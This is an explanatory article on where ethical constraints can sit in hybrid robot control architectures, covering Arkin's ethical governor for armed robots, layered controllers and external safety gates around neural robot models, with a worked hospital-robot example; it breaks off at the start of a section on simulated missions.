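# Ethical constraints in hybrid reactive-deliberative robot control: where they can be placed and how they fail

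## How does a robot combine fast reactions with slower planning?

A mobile robot has to do some things within milliseconds, such as braking for an obstacle, and others over seconds or minutes, such as finding a route through a building. A hybrid reactive-deliberative architecture runs both kinds of process side by side. Its reactive layer uses control loops to turn the latest sensor readings into motion, with little or no memory. Its deliberative layer uses a model of the world to choose goals and plans. Many designs put an executive between the two, which turns a plan into a sequence of activities and monitors each one.

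An ethical constraint in a hybrid robot consists of a rule about what the robot may, must or must not do, and a component that applies the rule. Much of the early work concerned armed robots and the laws of war, but a hospital robot that has to keep its distance from patients raises the same engineering problem. The component has to act on something in the controller, such as a goal, a plan or a motor command. These carry different amounts of information, and the robot has very different lengths of time to examine them, for reasons that go back to how the controller's layers developed.

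### Sense, plan, act

Until about 1985, most AI researchers designed a mobile robot's controller as a one-way chain called sense-plan-act. A sensing system turned raw sonar or camera data into a world model, a planner used the model and a goal to produce a plan, and an execution system carried out the plan. Nearly all the research went into modelling and planning because execution looked easy.

Gat (1998), in *On Three-Layer Architectures*, describes two ways the scheme failed, both of which left the robot acting on stored information that no longer matched the world. First, the world could change during planning, so the finished plan was already out of date. A person walking at 1.4 m/s covers 14 metres while a planner runs for ten seconds. Second, if one step turned out differently from what the planner had assumed, the later steps ran anyway, in a situation they were not meant for. Gat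 calls the result "running researcher syndrome", after the person who has to chase the robot to reach its emergency stop button.

Some laboratories kept the problem manageable by preparing the room. They used evenly lit walls of one colour, dark rubber baseboards that gave the camera a clear line to detect, and blocks with each face painted differently. A robot that shares a corridor with people has to work without these preparations.

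### Subsumption: control without a plan

Rodney Brooks (1986) divided the problem by task instead. *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot* lists eight levels of competence. At level 0 the robot avoids contact with objects, at level 1 it wanders about, and at level 2 it heads for distant places that look reachable. The higher levels cover mapping, reasoning about objects and making plans. The builder finishes level 0 as a complete working controller, debugs it and never alters it again. Level 1 then goes on top, where it reads data from level 0 and sometimes replaces it. The builder adds later levels in the same way. Brooks called this a subsumption architecture because a higher layer can subsume, or take over, the role of a lower one.

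Each layer is a network of small modules that pass messages along wires, with no shared memory or central control. One layer can interfere with another through inhibition, which blocks a module's output for a fixed time, or suppression, which replaces the messages arriving at a module's input with others. In Brooks's robot, level 0 treated every object the sonars detected as a source of repulsion that fell with the square of the distance, and a module named Runaway steered the robot away from the combined repulsion. At level 1, a module named Avoid combined the same repulsion with a heading that the robot picked at random about every ten seconds, and Avoid's commands suppressed Runaway's. Another level 0 module, Collide, still halted the robot whenever something appeared directly ahead.

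If a higher layer crashes or responds late, its suppression of the lower layer's commands lapses and they take effect again. The robot becomes less capable but still avoids obstacles. Brooks considered this one of the design's main attractions, and anyone adding a safety rule would want to keep it.

The physical robot was about 17 inches across, had a ring of twelve sonars, and ran in a laboratory and a machine room. With only level 0 running, it stayed in open space until someone approached, and two people could herd it through doorways or between rows of disk drives. With level 2, it headed for the far end of the room and detoured around people who walked in front of it. Brooks reported no collisions in several hours of running, but said the moving obstacles had been careful to move slowly. The robot could get stuck when a sonar error placed the goal behind a wall. The attraction to the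 goal and the repulsion from the wall then nearly cancelled, and the robot stood still until another module detected that it was idle and started a new scan.

Purely reactive robots soon reached the limits of what they could do. The most ambitious, Herbert, was built to fetch soda cans from offices, but Gat knew of no record of it ever doing so without a fault. He also quotes a critique by Ralph Hartley and Frank Pipitone, who had tried subsumption in 1991 and found that small changes to a low-level behaviour forced them to redesign the whole controller. They objected that subsumption lets high levels override low ones, when sometimes the low level should override the high one. They also found that very similar states of the world could mean different things in different contexts. Ethical rules often depend on context in this way. For example, the same person in the same corridor may be a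 visitor in the morning and a patient in the afternoon, but a sonar returns the same echo both times.

A robot without memory also has trouble with ordinary walls. Sonar that strikes a smooth surface at a shallow angle bounces away instead of returning, so the wall disappears from the readings. A robot that uses only the current reading may then drive into it. Remembering the wall for a few seconds would prevent this.

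Two later robots, Tooth and Rocky III, kept the layers but had higher ones advise lower ones instead of overriding them. In dozens of trials, they found small objects and carried them back to a light beacon without failing. But giving them a different job required rewriting their control program.

### One cycle through three layers

At least three groups, working more or less independently around 1990, arrived at the same solution, in which a sequencing mechanism connects a reactive controller at the bottom to a slow planner at the top. Gat, who led one of these groups, calls the parts the controller, the sequencer and the deliberator. His sequencer is the executive in the definition above. He explains the division by the information each part stores. The controller stores almost nothing, the executive keeps a record of what has happened so far, and the deliberator works with predictions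 of what will happen next.

His robot Alfred shows the parts in operation. Alfred was a cylinder twelve inches across, again with twelve sonars, which Gat's group entered in a 1993 contest. One event put it in a maze. It had an accurate map but no information about where on the map it was, and it had to search for a coffeepot and deliver it. (Alfred had no means of detecting a coffeepot, so it had to be told when one was nearby.)

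The cycle begins in Alfred's controller, which holds a small library of behaviours that each map sensor readings directly to motion. One turns the robot towards the nearest object and another follows a wall. Each pass through the control loop has to finish within a short, fixed time. A safety routine runs constantly beneath whichever behaviour is active. It backs the robot up after a forward collision, stops it if an obstacle is close in front, slows it if one is further off, and otherwise lets the speed rise gradually. Alfred slows down after a single reading of an obstacle but speeds up again only after several clear readings in a row, so an occasional missing echo does little harm.

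The executive chooses which behaviour is active. In the maze, it first switched on wall-finding, then wall-following, and classified an object as a wall only if Alfred could follow it for two metres. It also kept a list of Alfred's turns. After each turn, the deliberator compared the list with the wall shapes on the map until only one place matched, which gave Alfred's position. The deliberator could then search the map for a path, the executive turned the path into further behaviours, and the controller drove Alfred.

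Information has to travel up the layers as well as down. Gat requires a behaviour to "fail cognizantly", which means detecting when it is not doing its job so that another layer can step in. Alfred's wall-follower discarded any sonar reading much longer than the last known distance to the wall, and stopped the robot after two metres without a valid one. When an obstacle stood directly ahead, so that neither way of turning was obviously better, the controller did not turn and left the choice to the executive.

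The boundaries between layers are a matter of convenience. Gat thought the routine for backing away after a collision ideally belonged in the executive. He put it in the controller because the motors were already straining against the obstacle by the time the robot detected the impact, and the strain had to be relieved immediately.

Alfred was the only robot to complete the coffee event, and one person wrote its contest code in three days. A single contest is weak evidence for a general design, but the result supports Gat's point that quite simple planning is enough with an executive in the middle. Gat also says that "fast" and "slow" are relative to how quickly the surroundings change. A sufficiently fast planner could run inside the control loop, but nobody had managed to build one for realistic environments.

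### Which layer is in charge

The groups agreed on three layers but disagreed over which one should control the others. *Experiences with an Architecture for Intelligent Reactive Agents* (Bonasso, Firby and colleagues, 1997) describes 3T, a version in which the planner is in control. In the paper's example of a repair robot on a space station, the planner produces a list of tasks, the first of which is to travel to a camera site, and selects a stored procedure for it. The executive breaks the procedure down and activates a set of skills, the paper's term for behaviours, along with monitors that detect particular events. When the docking arm comes within tolerance of the site, a monitor signals this, the procedure ends, and the planner marks the task complete and starts the next one.

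In ATLANTIS, Gat's own architecture, the executive is in control and calls the planner when it needs a result. ATLANTIS and 3T both allow some exceptions to their usual direction of control. A 3T procedure can call a planning routine while it runs, and the ATLANTIS executive can request a complete plan and then follow it.

Because of this difference, a rule added to a 3T planner applies to each task before it starts, whereas the same rule in an ATLANTIS planner applies only to the questions the executive sends up, so it misses anything the executive handles as routine.

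### AuRA and its notation

Ronald Arkin's Autonomous Robot Architecture (AuRA) was among the first hybrids, and his later work on ethical constraints has the same foundations. *Planning to Behave* (Arkin and MacKenzie, 1994) describes a planner with three levels. A mission planner sets the broad aims, a navigator plots a route of straight segments through a stored map, and a pilot chooses behaviours and their settings for one segment at a time. Planning then stops, and the behaviours run without using the map. The planner resumes only if they cannot reach the goal. It first looks for another route in a model the robot has built along the way, then in the original map.

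Several behaviours are active at once, and their combined pushes and pulls determine how the robot moves. Move-to-goal exerts a constant pull towards the target, and avoid-static-obstacle pushes the robot away from anything too near.

The notation for this appears in Arkin and Briggs (2010), in *Governing Lethal Behavior*, a set of course slides on Arkin's design for armed robots. A single behaviour β maps a stimulus s to a response r:

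β(s) → r

The stimulus has two parts, s = (p, λ), where p is the kind of thing perceived and λ is how certain the perception is. If λ falls below a threshold τ, the response is null and the behaviour contributes nothing. For the robot as a whole,

ρ = C(G * B(S))

Here S is the list of current stimuli and B is the list of behaviours, so B(S) is the list of the behaviours' responses. G holds a gain, or weight, for each response. The coordination function C merges the weighted responses into ρ, the overt response, which is what the robot does.

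The robot's motion depends heavily on C, as a made-up example shows. Each response is a pair of numbers, the first for forward motion and the second for leftward motion. Move-to-goal gives (1, 0) with a gain of 1. An obstacle ahead and to the right makes the avoidance behaviour give (−0.4, 0.5) with a gain of 2, so its weighted response is (−0.8, 1). If C adds the weighted responses, ρ is (0.2, 1) and the robot moves left and slightly forward. If C picks only the strongest, ρ is (−0.8, 1) and the robot moves backward and left.

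Either way, ρ is just a pair of numbers, with no record of which object the robot was avoiding or how certain the detection was. A component that tests ρ against a rule, such as the ethical governor in *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009), therefore needs a separate source of facts about the situation.

The slides also distinguish two kinds of constraint, using terms from deontic logic, the logic of duties and permissions. A prohibition rules out an action, while an obligation requires one. The rest of the subject also needs the term "permission", which allows an action without requiring it.

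### The same division in 2026

Neural networks have replaced most of the hand-written parts in the newest robots, but planning and movement are still handled separately. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes the two main models in Google DeepMind's current system, announced in July 2026. Gemini Robotics ER 2 is a vision-language model, which takes in images and text. It observes the room, works out the steps of a task, talks to people and tracks progress. Gemini Robotics 2 is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a network that maps camera images and a verbal instruction directly to robot motion. It controls complete humanoids as well as two-armed machines.

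When a humanoid running the VLA is asked to put a watering can into a green bin on the bottom shelf, it walks to the table, picks up the can, carries it to the bin and sets it down. For longer jobs, ER 2 issues the steps one at a time, over several minutes and hundreds of decisions, and retries steps that fail. In the older vocabulary, ER 2 does the deliberator's work and most of the executive's.

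What passes between the layers has changed. Alfred's executive picked from a short list of named behaviours, and an engineer could read the code for each. A VLA receives an instruction in ordinary language, and a network's weights map it to joint movements, so there is no wall-following routine for an engineer to inspect.

Parada gives no update rates for either model and acknowledges that the robots still need to move faster. DeepMind also offers a smaller VLA that runs on the robot itself, for uses that cannot tolerate network delay. However, one safety function is in the reasoning model, ER 2, which can call for a safe stop when a person comes too close. By Gat's reasoning, whether that function belongs there depends on how quickly ER 2 responds compared with how quickly people move.

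### A hospital robot as a running example

The following robot is invented, and its numbers are round so that the arithmetic stays easy. It delivers supplies on a hospital ward. It travels at 1 m/s and brakes at 1 m/s², so from full speed it needs one second and half a metre to stop (distance = v²/2a = 1/2). Three processes run at different rates:

| Process | Runs | Time between results | Distance covered at full speed |
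|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive loop | 50 times a second | 0.02 s | 2 cm |
| Person classifier | 5 times a second | 0.2 s | 20 cm |
| Planner | every 2 seconds | 2 s | 2 m |

The reactive loop reads the range sensors and can stop or steer the robot. The classifier labels people in the camera image. The planner chooses the route, and a simple executive turns the route into behaviours such as following a corridor or passing through a door.

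The robot has one rule: stay at least 1 metre from any patient under treatment. This is a prohibition, since it rules out certain positions and requires no particular action. To obey it when heading straight for such a patient, the robot must start braking at least 1.5 metres away. It can travel 2 metres between plans. The reactive loop could respond a hundred times in that interval, but its range sensors only measure distance. The classifier can identify an object as a person. Neither can detect whether that person is a patient or is being treated.

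## Where in the controller can an ethical constraint be placed?

An order to the hospital robot passes six places where a designer could add a check. Someone accepts the job, the planner picks a route, and the executive switches behaviours on. The behaviours propose motions, a coordination function merges these into one command, and the motors carry it out within their physical limits. At the start there is plenty of time and information about the job, but the situation can still change before the robot acts. Near the motors, the command is exactly what the robot is about to do, but it is only a few numbers, and the next command follows within hundredths of a second.

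The times in this table are those of the hospital robot.

| Insertion point | Information it has | Time to answer | What it can do about a violation | Actions that never pass through it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of the mission | The order, who gave it, stored data such as a treatment schedule | Minutes | Refuse or postpone the job, attach rules to it, require a person's signature | Anything the robot does in response to events after it sets off |
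| Planner | Goal, map, expected positions of people | 2 s | Choose another route, or report that there is none | Detours around obstacles; steps the executive handles without planning |
| Executive | Current step, recent history, signals from monitors | About 0.2 s if it relies on the person classifier | Withhold, replace or pause a behaviour; request a new plan | Single motions of a behaviour that is already running |
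| Individual behaviour | Its own stimulus and its own response | 0.02 s | Restrict its response, or contribute nothing | Other behaviours' responses, and the merged command |
| Between coordination and actuators | The merged command, plus any evidence that other components supply | 0.02 s | Pass, change or block the command; notify the planner and the operator | Commands that reach the motors by another path; failures to act |
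| Actuator limits | Motor speed, force and current | About a millisecond, or none if the limit is mechanical | Cap speed or force, cut the power | No motion escapes it, but speech and data transfers do |

### The hospital rule at each point

Suppose a nurse orders a delivery to bed 7 for 10:00, when the schedule lists a dressing change there. A check at acceptance can apply the 1-metre rule without sensors by postponing the job to 10:30. It cannot apply the rule if staff begin treating a patient in the corridor at 10:05, because the schedule doesn't list that treatment.

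The planner can draw a 1-metre margin around each patient it has on record and keep the route outside it. In a corridor 3 metres wide, a patient is being treated on a trolley that takes up 1 metre along the left wall. The robot is half a metre wide, so it can pass up to 1.5 metres from the trolley, and the planner approves the route. Then someone parks a linen cart that sticks out 0.6 metres from the right wall, which reduces the maximum clearance to 0.9 metres, less than the required margin. The robot's obstacle avoidance still steers through the gap because the gap is wide enough for the robot, and the planner may not run again for two seconds. In a controller like AuRA, the planner would not run again while the behaviours were making progress.

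A check in the executive can hold the robot at the door of a treatment room until a monitor signals that the treatment is over. The executive is also a sensible place to record that a treatment has begun, since the behaviours below it keep almost no memory. But once the executive has activated "follow the corridor", it does not check each wheel movement.

A designer can place the constraint in the individual behaviours. For example, the designer might limit each one to an approach speed of 0.3 m/s near a patient, from which the robot stops in 4.5 centimetres. If two behaviours both output 0.3 m/s and the coordination function adds them, the robot approaches at 0.6 m/s and needs 18 centimetres to stop, even though each behaviour is within its limit. The robot stays within the limit if the coordination function picks one behaviour's output instead of adding them.

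A check on the merged command avoids this problem and also covers the detour around the cart. It can brake instead whenever a command would take the robot too close. But without separate evidence of who is under treatment, it has to either stop the robot for everyone, which makes it useless in a busy corridor, or stop it for no one.

Finally, the builder could cap the motors at 0.3 m/s everywhere. This would make collisions gentler but would not enforce the rule, because the robot could still park right beside a patient's bed. It would also increase the time needed to travel a 60-metre corridor from 60 seconds to 200.

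The rule therefore needs at least two of these points. The schedule and the executive can indicate when a treatment is under way, and a check close to the motors can apply the rule to everything the robot does. This works only if some component passes the treatment status down to the check in time.

### The four components of Arkin's design

Arkin's 2007 design for armed robots has components at three of the six points, and a fourth that acts after a violation. In *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment*, his final report to the US Army Research Office, Arkin (2009) summarises the design as four recommendations: suppress unethical behaviour once the robot has proposed it, build constraints into behaviours from the start, adapt after a violation using a model of emotion, and advise operators of their responsibility.

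**Responsibility advisor.** This component works at the acceptance of the mission. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, describe a prototype with five steps:

1. The operator enters a name, a military ID number and the date of their last training, and a server verifies them.
2. The operator picks a mission from a list that a commander has already approved.
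3. The screen shows the mission's obligations one at a time in plain language, with related cases from the news, and the operator accepts each one.
4. The screen shows any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training, again for acceptance.
5. The operator types their name to take responsibility, and the advisor passes the obligations and prohibitions to the governor.

Obligations come first because the design permits lethal force only where an obligation calls for it; the absence of a prohibition is not enough. Every use of force should therefore be traceable to an instruction that a named person accepted. Arkin and colleagues also hold responsible the people who write the rules of engagement and those who translate them into a form the machine can use. On a hospital ward, an equivalent record would show who sent the robot and who last edited the treatment schedule.

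The advisor also handles overrides during the mission. A single operator can immediately withdraw permission to fire. Granting permission against the governor's decision takes two people with separate codes, and the system reports the override to military lawyers and international authorities. The designers thought it might be wiser to omit this second kind of override, so that the system could only err by not firing.

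They specify both kinds of override with a single exclusive-or function, in which an override reverses the governor's output. Taken literally, this is hazardous. An operator might reverse "fire" to "do not fire" a moment before new evidence changes the governor's output to "do not fire". If the override is still in force, it reverses the new output too and permits the weapon to fire. Separate signals for the two kinds of override would prevent this.

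In the feasibility test, an experimenter played a new user in two scenarios, and the advisor displayed the correct obligations and prohibitions in both. This tested only the advisor's screens. The team left it to later experiments to test whether operators who have clicked through them follow the laws of war more closely.

In **ethical behavioural control**, the designer restricts each behaviour so that every response it can produce belongs to the permitted set. This is the least developed of the four components. The final report lists prototypes of the other three but not of this one, and Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, counts it among the "daunting problems" that remain. It is hard partly because limiting each behaviour does not automatically limit their combined response, as with the two behaviours that together approached a patient at 0.6 m/s.

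Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2016), in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, describe the ethical governor as a "bolt-on" between the hybrid controller and the actuators. If a proposed lethal response is not permitted, the governor suppresses it or substitutes a permitted alternative, then notifies the planner and the operator. Engineers can add the governor to an existing controller without redesigning the behaviours. However, it evaluates only lethal responses, so it does not check an aircraft's route to its target.

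**Ethical adaptor.** The adaptor makes the robot more restricted after a violation. It keeps a number called guilt, which is only a variable: Arkin and colleagues state that the robot does not feel anything. Before firing, the governor estimates the collateral damage. Afterwards, the adaptor compares the estimate with the damage that the robot or people nearby report. If the actual damage exceeds the estimate by more than a set threshold, guilt rises by

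guilt = a × (B − θ)

B is a weighted sum of harms, such as civilian deaths and damage to buildings. θ is a threshold fixed for each robot at the start of the mission. The factor a lies between 0 and 1 and is smaller for more important missions, so the same number of deaths restricts the robot less.

In one simulated scenario, an unmanned rotorcraft drops a guided bomb after predicting no civilian harm. Two civilians die and a building is badly damaged. With a at 0.75 and no deduction for θ, the calculation is

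0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75

The first term, for the two deaths, adds only 1.5 points, while the other two, for underestimating the deaths and the damage, together add 56.25. With these weights, the adaptor mainly penalises bad prediction. Arkin and colleagues chose the weights arbitrarily, as placeholders, so anyone adopting the formula would have to decide whether this balance is right.

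As guilt rises, the adaptor disables weapons class by class, starting with the most destructive. When guilt reaches its maximum, 100 in this scenario, the adaptor disables all weapons, and the robot can only do work such as reconnaissance. Guilt never falls during a mission unless an operator overrides it.

An adaptor for the hospital robot might halve its top speed for the rest of the shift after it comes within a metre of a patient. This doesn't protect the first patient. It also works only if something detects the violation, and a robot that failed to recognise a patient beforehand may well fail again afterwards. In the rotorcraft scenario, it was ground forces who discovered the two deaths.

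None of the four components checks plans, although the governor can prompt the planner to make a new one. Arkin told Robohub in an interview that he believed the design could move from weapons to service robots, and that his group had already developed an "intervening" ethical governor for health care.

### Training the constraint in, or keeping it outside

Robots that run on neural networks offer fewer places to insert a constraint. A vision-language-action (VLA) model has no separate behaviours for a designer to restrict and no coordination function to merge them. A developer can train the constraint into the network's weights, or leave the model unchanged and check its plans and commands from outside. Training it in amounts to ethical behavioural control for a single, very large behaviour whose possible responses nobody can list. Researchers disagree about how far to rely on each approach.

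The first argument for training is its record in language models. In *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) oppose relying on training but grant that training on human feedback can substantially shift a model's behaviour towards what users intend. Some developers also train models on written principles. Others propose making safety an objective from the first stage of training, so that the model's internal representations reflect what is dangerous.

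There are further reasons to train a constraint into a robot's model. A vision-language-action model (VLA) can use the whole camera image and the instruction, which a check on motor commands lacks. A trained-in constraint shapes each movement as the model produces it, so the robot does not have to wait for a second component. A model that seldom proposes a forbidden movement also seldom has to stop halfway through one, and stopping there can itself be dangerous. In an example from Kim and colleagues, a household robot is carrying a hot pan to the counter when a child walks towards its path. An external rule against hot objects near children rejects the plan, and the robot freezes in mid-movement, still holding the pan.

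Their main objection to relying on training is that no other part of the robot can stop a bad decision by the model before it reaches the motors. Even a well-trained model can fail in a situation unlike its training data. Catastrophic accidents are also rare in real-world datasets, so a model has the least chance to learn from the worst failures. Requirements also change after a robot enters service. If the ward extended its margin from 1 metre to 1.5, an engineer could edit one number in an external check and test the result, but changing a trained-in margin might require retraining the model.

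The proposed architecture has a monitoring layer and two gates. The monitors assess the outputs of perception, planning and control. The decision gate checks each plan before the robot starts it, and can reject the plan, request another or ask the user what they meant. The action gate is a safety filter that checks each motor command and changes it where necessary to keep the robot within physical limits. In the table's terms, the decision gate is at the planner's output and the action gate is just before the actuators.

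For the hot pan, they suggest using both gates. The monitoring layer turns "child near a hot object" into a moving zone that the robot must stay out of, with a radius of 1 metre instead of the 0.3 metres needed to avoid a collision. The decision gate lets the robot continue as long as the action gate can keep it outside the zone, so the robot slows down, takes a wider path and puts the pan down further away. The same method suits the hospital rule. "Patient under treatment" becomes a circle with a 1-metre radius, and a fast component can keep the robot outside it without medical information.

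This is a position paper, and its example of the pan and the child is hypothetical. Kim and colleagues did not measure how often such gates would prevent harm or obstruct a harmless task. The argument is strongest for physical limits, where an action gate can use geometry and a model of the robot's motion. It is weaker for rules that depend on meaning. In their household example, the monitoring layer relies partly on a language model to judge whether a plan makes sense. Placing this check outside the planner ensures that it takes place, but its result can still be wrong. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that two models may share training data and so make the same mistakes, and that a large model may be slow to respond. They suggest keeping the action gate cautious until the response arrives.

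The paper also describes guardrails as a complement to training, so the disagreement is narrower than its title implies. Hardly anyone would object to a model that proposes fewer dangerous actions, but there is a dispute over whether its commands should reach the motors without an independent check. For a robot heavy or fast enough to injure someone, the case for an independent action gate seems stronger, because the gate is useful even if the model is only occasionally wrong.

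### An external layer in simulation

In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested an external layer on a simulated robot arm with a mobile base. The planning agent cannot command the robot directly and must request one of six registered skills. Each skill has a file listing its preconditions, required permissions, risk level and how to undo it. An admission stage checks whether the current environment allows the skill. A policy stage then examines the particular request, such as a grasp with a given force, and allows it, modifies it, denies it or refers it to a person. While the skill runs, a watcher monitors it for violations. If one occurs, a recovery manager selects a fallback, which may be to retry, return to a safe state or hand over to a human.

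The team ran 1,000 randomised trials of each method on each task, across four environment profiles with different rules. In half of the trials the agent requested something unauthorised, and in the other half the simulator introduced a problem during execution, such as too much force or a person coming too close. Two of the five comparison methods imitated AutoRT and RoboGuard, existing systems that check plans only before execution. AutoRT screens tasks against a written "robot constitution", and RoboGuard checks in two stages.

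| Method | Unauthorised requests blocked | Violations detected during execution | Unsafe execution continued | Successful recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33.4% |
| Fixed rules before execution | 59.5% | 0% | 100% | 46.0% |
| Checks inside each skill | 59.5% | 35.1% | 64.9% | 58.0% |
| AutoRT-style | 96.2% | 0% | 100% | 32.0% |
| RoboGuard-style | 96.2% | 0% | 100% | 38.3% |
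| Full external layer | 96.2% | 61.3% | 22.2% | 90.7% |

The gap in the second column of percentages comes largely from how the experiment was set up. The simulated watcher did not interpret sensor data. It detected each violation with a probability that the team had set in advance for each profile. These probabilities averaged 60%, so the 61.3% result largely reproduces that average. The methods that scored zero had no watcher. The experiment therefore cannot show how often a real robot would notice that it was breaking a rule. It also did not include a model trained to follow the rules, so it does not settle the dispute over training.

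The simulation by Qin and colleagues illustrates what each stage contributes. Checks before execution blocked the same share of unauthorised requests with or without a watcher, but they could not respond to anything that happened later. In a separate run, removing the admission stage reduced the share of blocked requests from 97.2% to 50.9%. Removing the recovery manager cut successful recoveries from 93.0% to 31.1%. The full layer rejected no legitimate requests, which Qin and colleagues attribute to the clear line between permitted and forbidden actions in their simulation. They expect false rejections on real robots.

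The two checks before execution took 0.47 microseconds on average. The hospital robot's reactive loop has 20 milliseconds, more than 40,000 times as long. Looking up a rule is therefore unlikely to delay the loop, and it takes far less time than recognising the patient.

The watcher was worst at detecting people who came too close, with a detection rate of 24.8%, mainly because it monitored human proximity in only one of its four profiles, the one for spaces shared with people. A hospital robot would always use that profile and should do better. But someone has to select the profile, and if they choose the wrong one, the robot won't check its distance from patients.

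## How does an ethical governor decide whether to let an action through?

The ethical governor that Arkin's group built in 2009 sits between the behaviours and the actuators and checks only lethal responses. It is named after James Watt's steam engine governor, a mechanical device that kept the engine running within set limits. As before, ρ is the response that the behavioural controller proposes.

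The prototype ran in MissionLab, the group's software for specifying and simulating robot missions. One half of the prototype, evidential reasoning, turns data into statements about the situation, and the other, constraint application, tests those statements against the rules. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) surveyed the main systems of this kind and found that only the governors made this division explicit. The division allows a researcher to test the rules without working sensors, as Arkin's group did.

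### From a proposed action to a list of facts

Each time the controller proposes a lethal response, the governor runs through one cycle:

1. The evidence generator receives ρ, along with sensor data, information about the target, the boundaries of the mission area and any intelligence from outside the robot.
2. It converts these into assertions, each either true or false. One might be "the target is inside a kill zone", meaning an area where the rules of engagement allow the robot to fire.
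3. It writes the assertions to the evidence blackboard, a shared memory that the other half of the governor reads.
4. The constraint marshaller fetches every active constraint from two databases. Long-term memory holds the laws of war, which rarely change. Short-term memory holds the rules of engagement for the current mission.
5. The constraint interpreter evaluates the constraints against the assertions.
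6. The interpreter sends its result to the lethality permitter, the gate in front of the actuators.

If the governor refuses a response, the permitter blocks it and the robot resumes its mission. The governor also reports which constraint failed, so the planner or a human commander can look for another course of action.

The governor recomputes the evidence every cycle. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026), which proposes a way to score a robot's conduct over time, points out that governors evaluate individual actions or short plans. A hospital robot could pass a sleeping patient's bed at a permitted distance forty times in one night, and such a governor would approve every pass. Arkin's ethical adaptor keeps a running total, but adds to it only when the harm exceeds the governor's estimate.

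### What a constraint contains

Arkin and colleagues give the format of a constraint and one complete example, a rule that protects cultural property.

| Field | Purpose | Entry in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Marks the constraint as a prohibition or an obligation | Prohibition |
| Origin | Names the source of the rule | Laws of war |
| Active | Switches the constraint on or off for a mission | On |
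| Brief description | Gives people a short label | Cultural proximity prohibition |
| Full description | States the rule in ordinary language | No attacks on cultural property, including religious, artistic and scientific buildings |
| Classification | Sets the order in which the governor processes constraints | None listed |
| Logical form | States the condition that the interpreter evaluates | The robot has identified the target AND the target is close to a cultural landmark |

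Only the type, the active switch and the logical form affect the result. The descriptions are for people, such as an operator who wants to know why the robot did not fire. The logical form describes the forbidden situation, so it is true when the action would break the rule. Whoever writes the evidence generator also has to choose the distance that counts as "close".

This format lets the governor use very simple logic. Duties and bans differ only in their label, and the interpreter, a small Lisp program, only has to check whether each formula is true. Arkin and colleagues considered this sufficient because the laws of war and the rules of engagement are fairly clear about what they forbid and require. They thought deontic logic would suit health care better because it allows deeper reasoning about duties.

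In an interview, *Technical challenges in machine ethics* (Weng, 2017), Arkin said that his group aimed to encode only the laws of war that apply to a narrow task, such as clearing a building. The governor cannot enforce a rule that nobody has encoded, so its safety depends on the robot staying within that task.

### The decision rule

The interpreter's algorithm runs only while the mission authorises lethal force, there is a military need for it, and a person has accepted responsibility. The robot must also have identified the target with enough certainty. The response then has to pass three tests, in this order:

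1. Every active prohibition is false.
2. At least one active obligation is true.
3. A search finds a proportionate way to carry out the response.

With F for the set of active prohibitions, O for the set of active obligations and E for the evidence, the rule is

permit(ρ) = [every c in F is false given E] AND [some c in O is true given E] AND [the search succeeds]

The governor blocks the response if any prohibition is true, however many obligations are also true, because it does not weigh prohibitions against obligations. It also blocks the response if no obligation is true, even if nothing forbids it.

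The robot's next step after a refusal depends on the reason. If a target has surrendered or is wounded, the robot notifies friendly forces to take a prisoner. If the action violates any other prohibition, the robot reports the problem, replans and continues. If the action was refused only because there was no obligation to fire, the robot continues without replanning.

An obligation in this design works more like a permission. The governor only examines responses that the controller has already generated, so the rule "enemy convoys must be engaged" never causes an attack. It only removes one obstacle to an attack that is already among those responses.

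If no obligations are loaded, the second test fails and the robot cannot fire, but if no prohibitions are loaded, the first test passes automatically. Under this rule alone, a fault that emptied long-term memory would make the governor more permissive, because it would remove the laws of war but leave the mission's obligations in place. A builder would need a separate check that the prohibitions had loaded.

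The first test works well for the hospital robot, whose rule becomes a prohibition with the logical form "the person is a patient under treatment AND the command would bring the robot within 1 metre". The second test is too restrictive. If every movement needed an obligation, a robot with no delivery in progress could not roll aside for a stretcher unless someone had written a duty to make way. Arkin's group had good reason to demand a positive justification for lethal force, where doing nothing is usually the safer error, but for ordinary motion the absence of a prohibition is probably enough.

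### The search for a proportionate response

The laws of war also forbid harm to civilians that is out of proportion to the military gain. An older principle, double effect, excuses harm that the attacker foresees but does not intend. The governor follows a stricter version by the philosopher Michael Walzer, double intention, which also requires the attacker to try to reduce the harm. Its designers turned this into a search:

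1. Select the most effective means available for the target.
2. Find the positions from which it would achieve the aim.
3. Discard any position that would break a prohibition.
4. For each remaining position, estimate the damage to buildings and the number of casualties, and keep the position with the least harm.
5. If that harm is acceptable for a target of this priority, return the means and the position, and stop.
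6. Otherwise, take the next most effective means and repeat from step 2. If none is left, report failure, and the governor blocks the response.

A person assigns the target a priority from 1 to 5, and a table sets how much collateral damage (harm to civilians or their property) is acceptable at each priority. The table allows none at priority 1, a low level at 2, a medium level at 3 and 4, and a high level at 5. Arkin's group invented these values for the demonstration. Since "high" is the top category, the table rules out nothing at priority 5, and only the prohibitions limit the choice.

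The search minimises harm for one means at a time and stops at the first acceptable result. Suppose the hospital robot used this method at night, trying full speed first because it is most effective, then half speed, with a limit of five woken patients. Its best route at full speed wakes four, so the search accepts that route and never tries half speed, where another route would wake nobody. To find the least harmful acceptable option, the search would have to examine all the means before choosing.

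The first published version of the governor's main algorithm went straight from this search to "engage target", with no step for a failed search. The accompanying text said that the governor would block the response if the search failed, but an engineer who followed the algorithm alone might have built a governor that fired even when it found no proportionate option. Arkin and colleagues later added the missing branch.

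### Two simulated missions

Arkin's group described two missions in detail. In both, a simulated drone flies a set route over an area with two kill zones, where the enemy units have priority 2.

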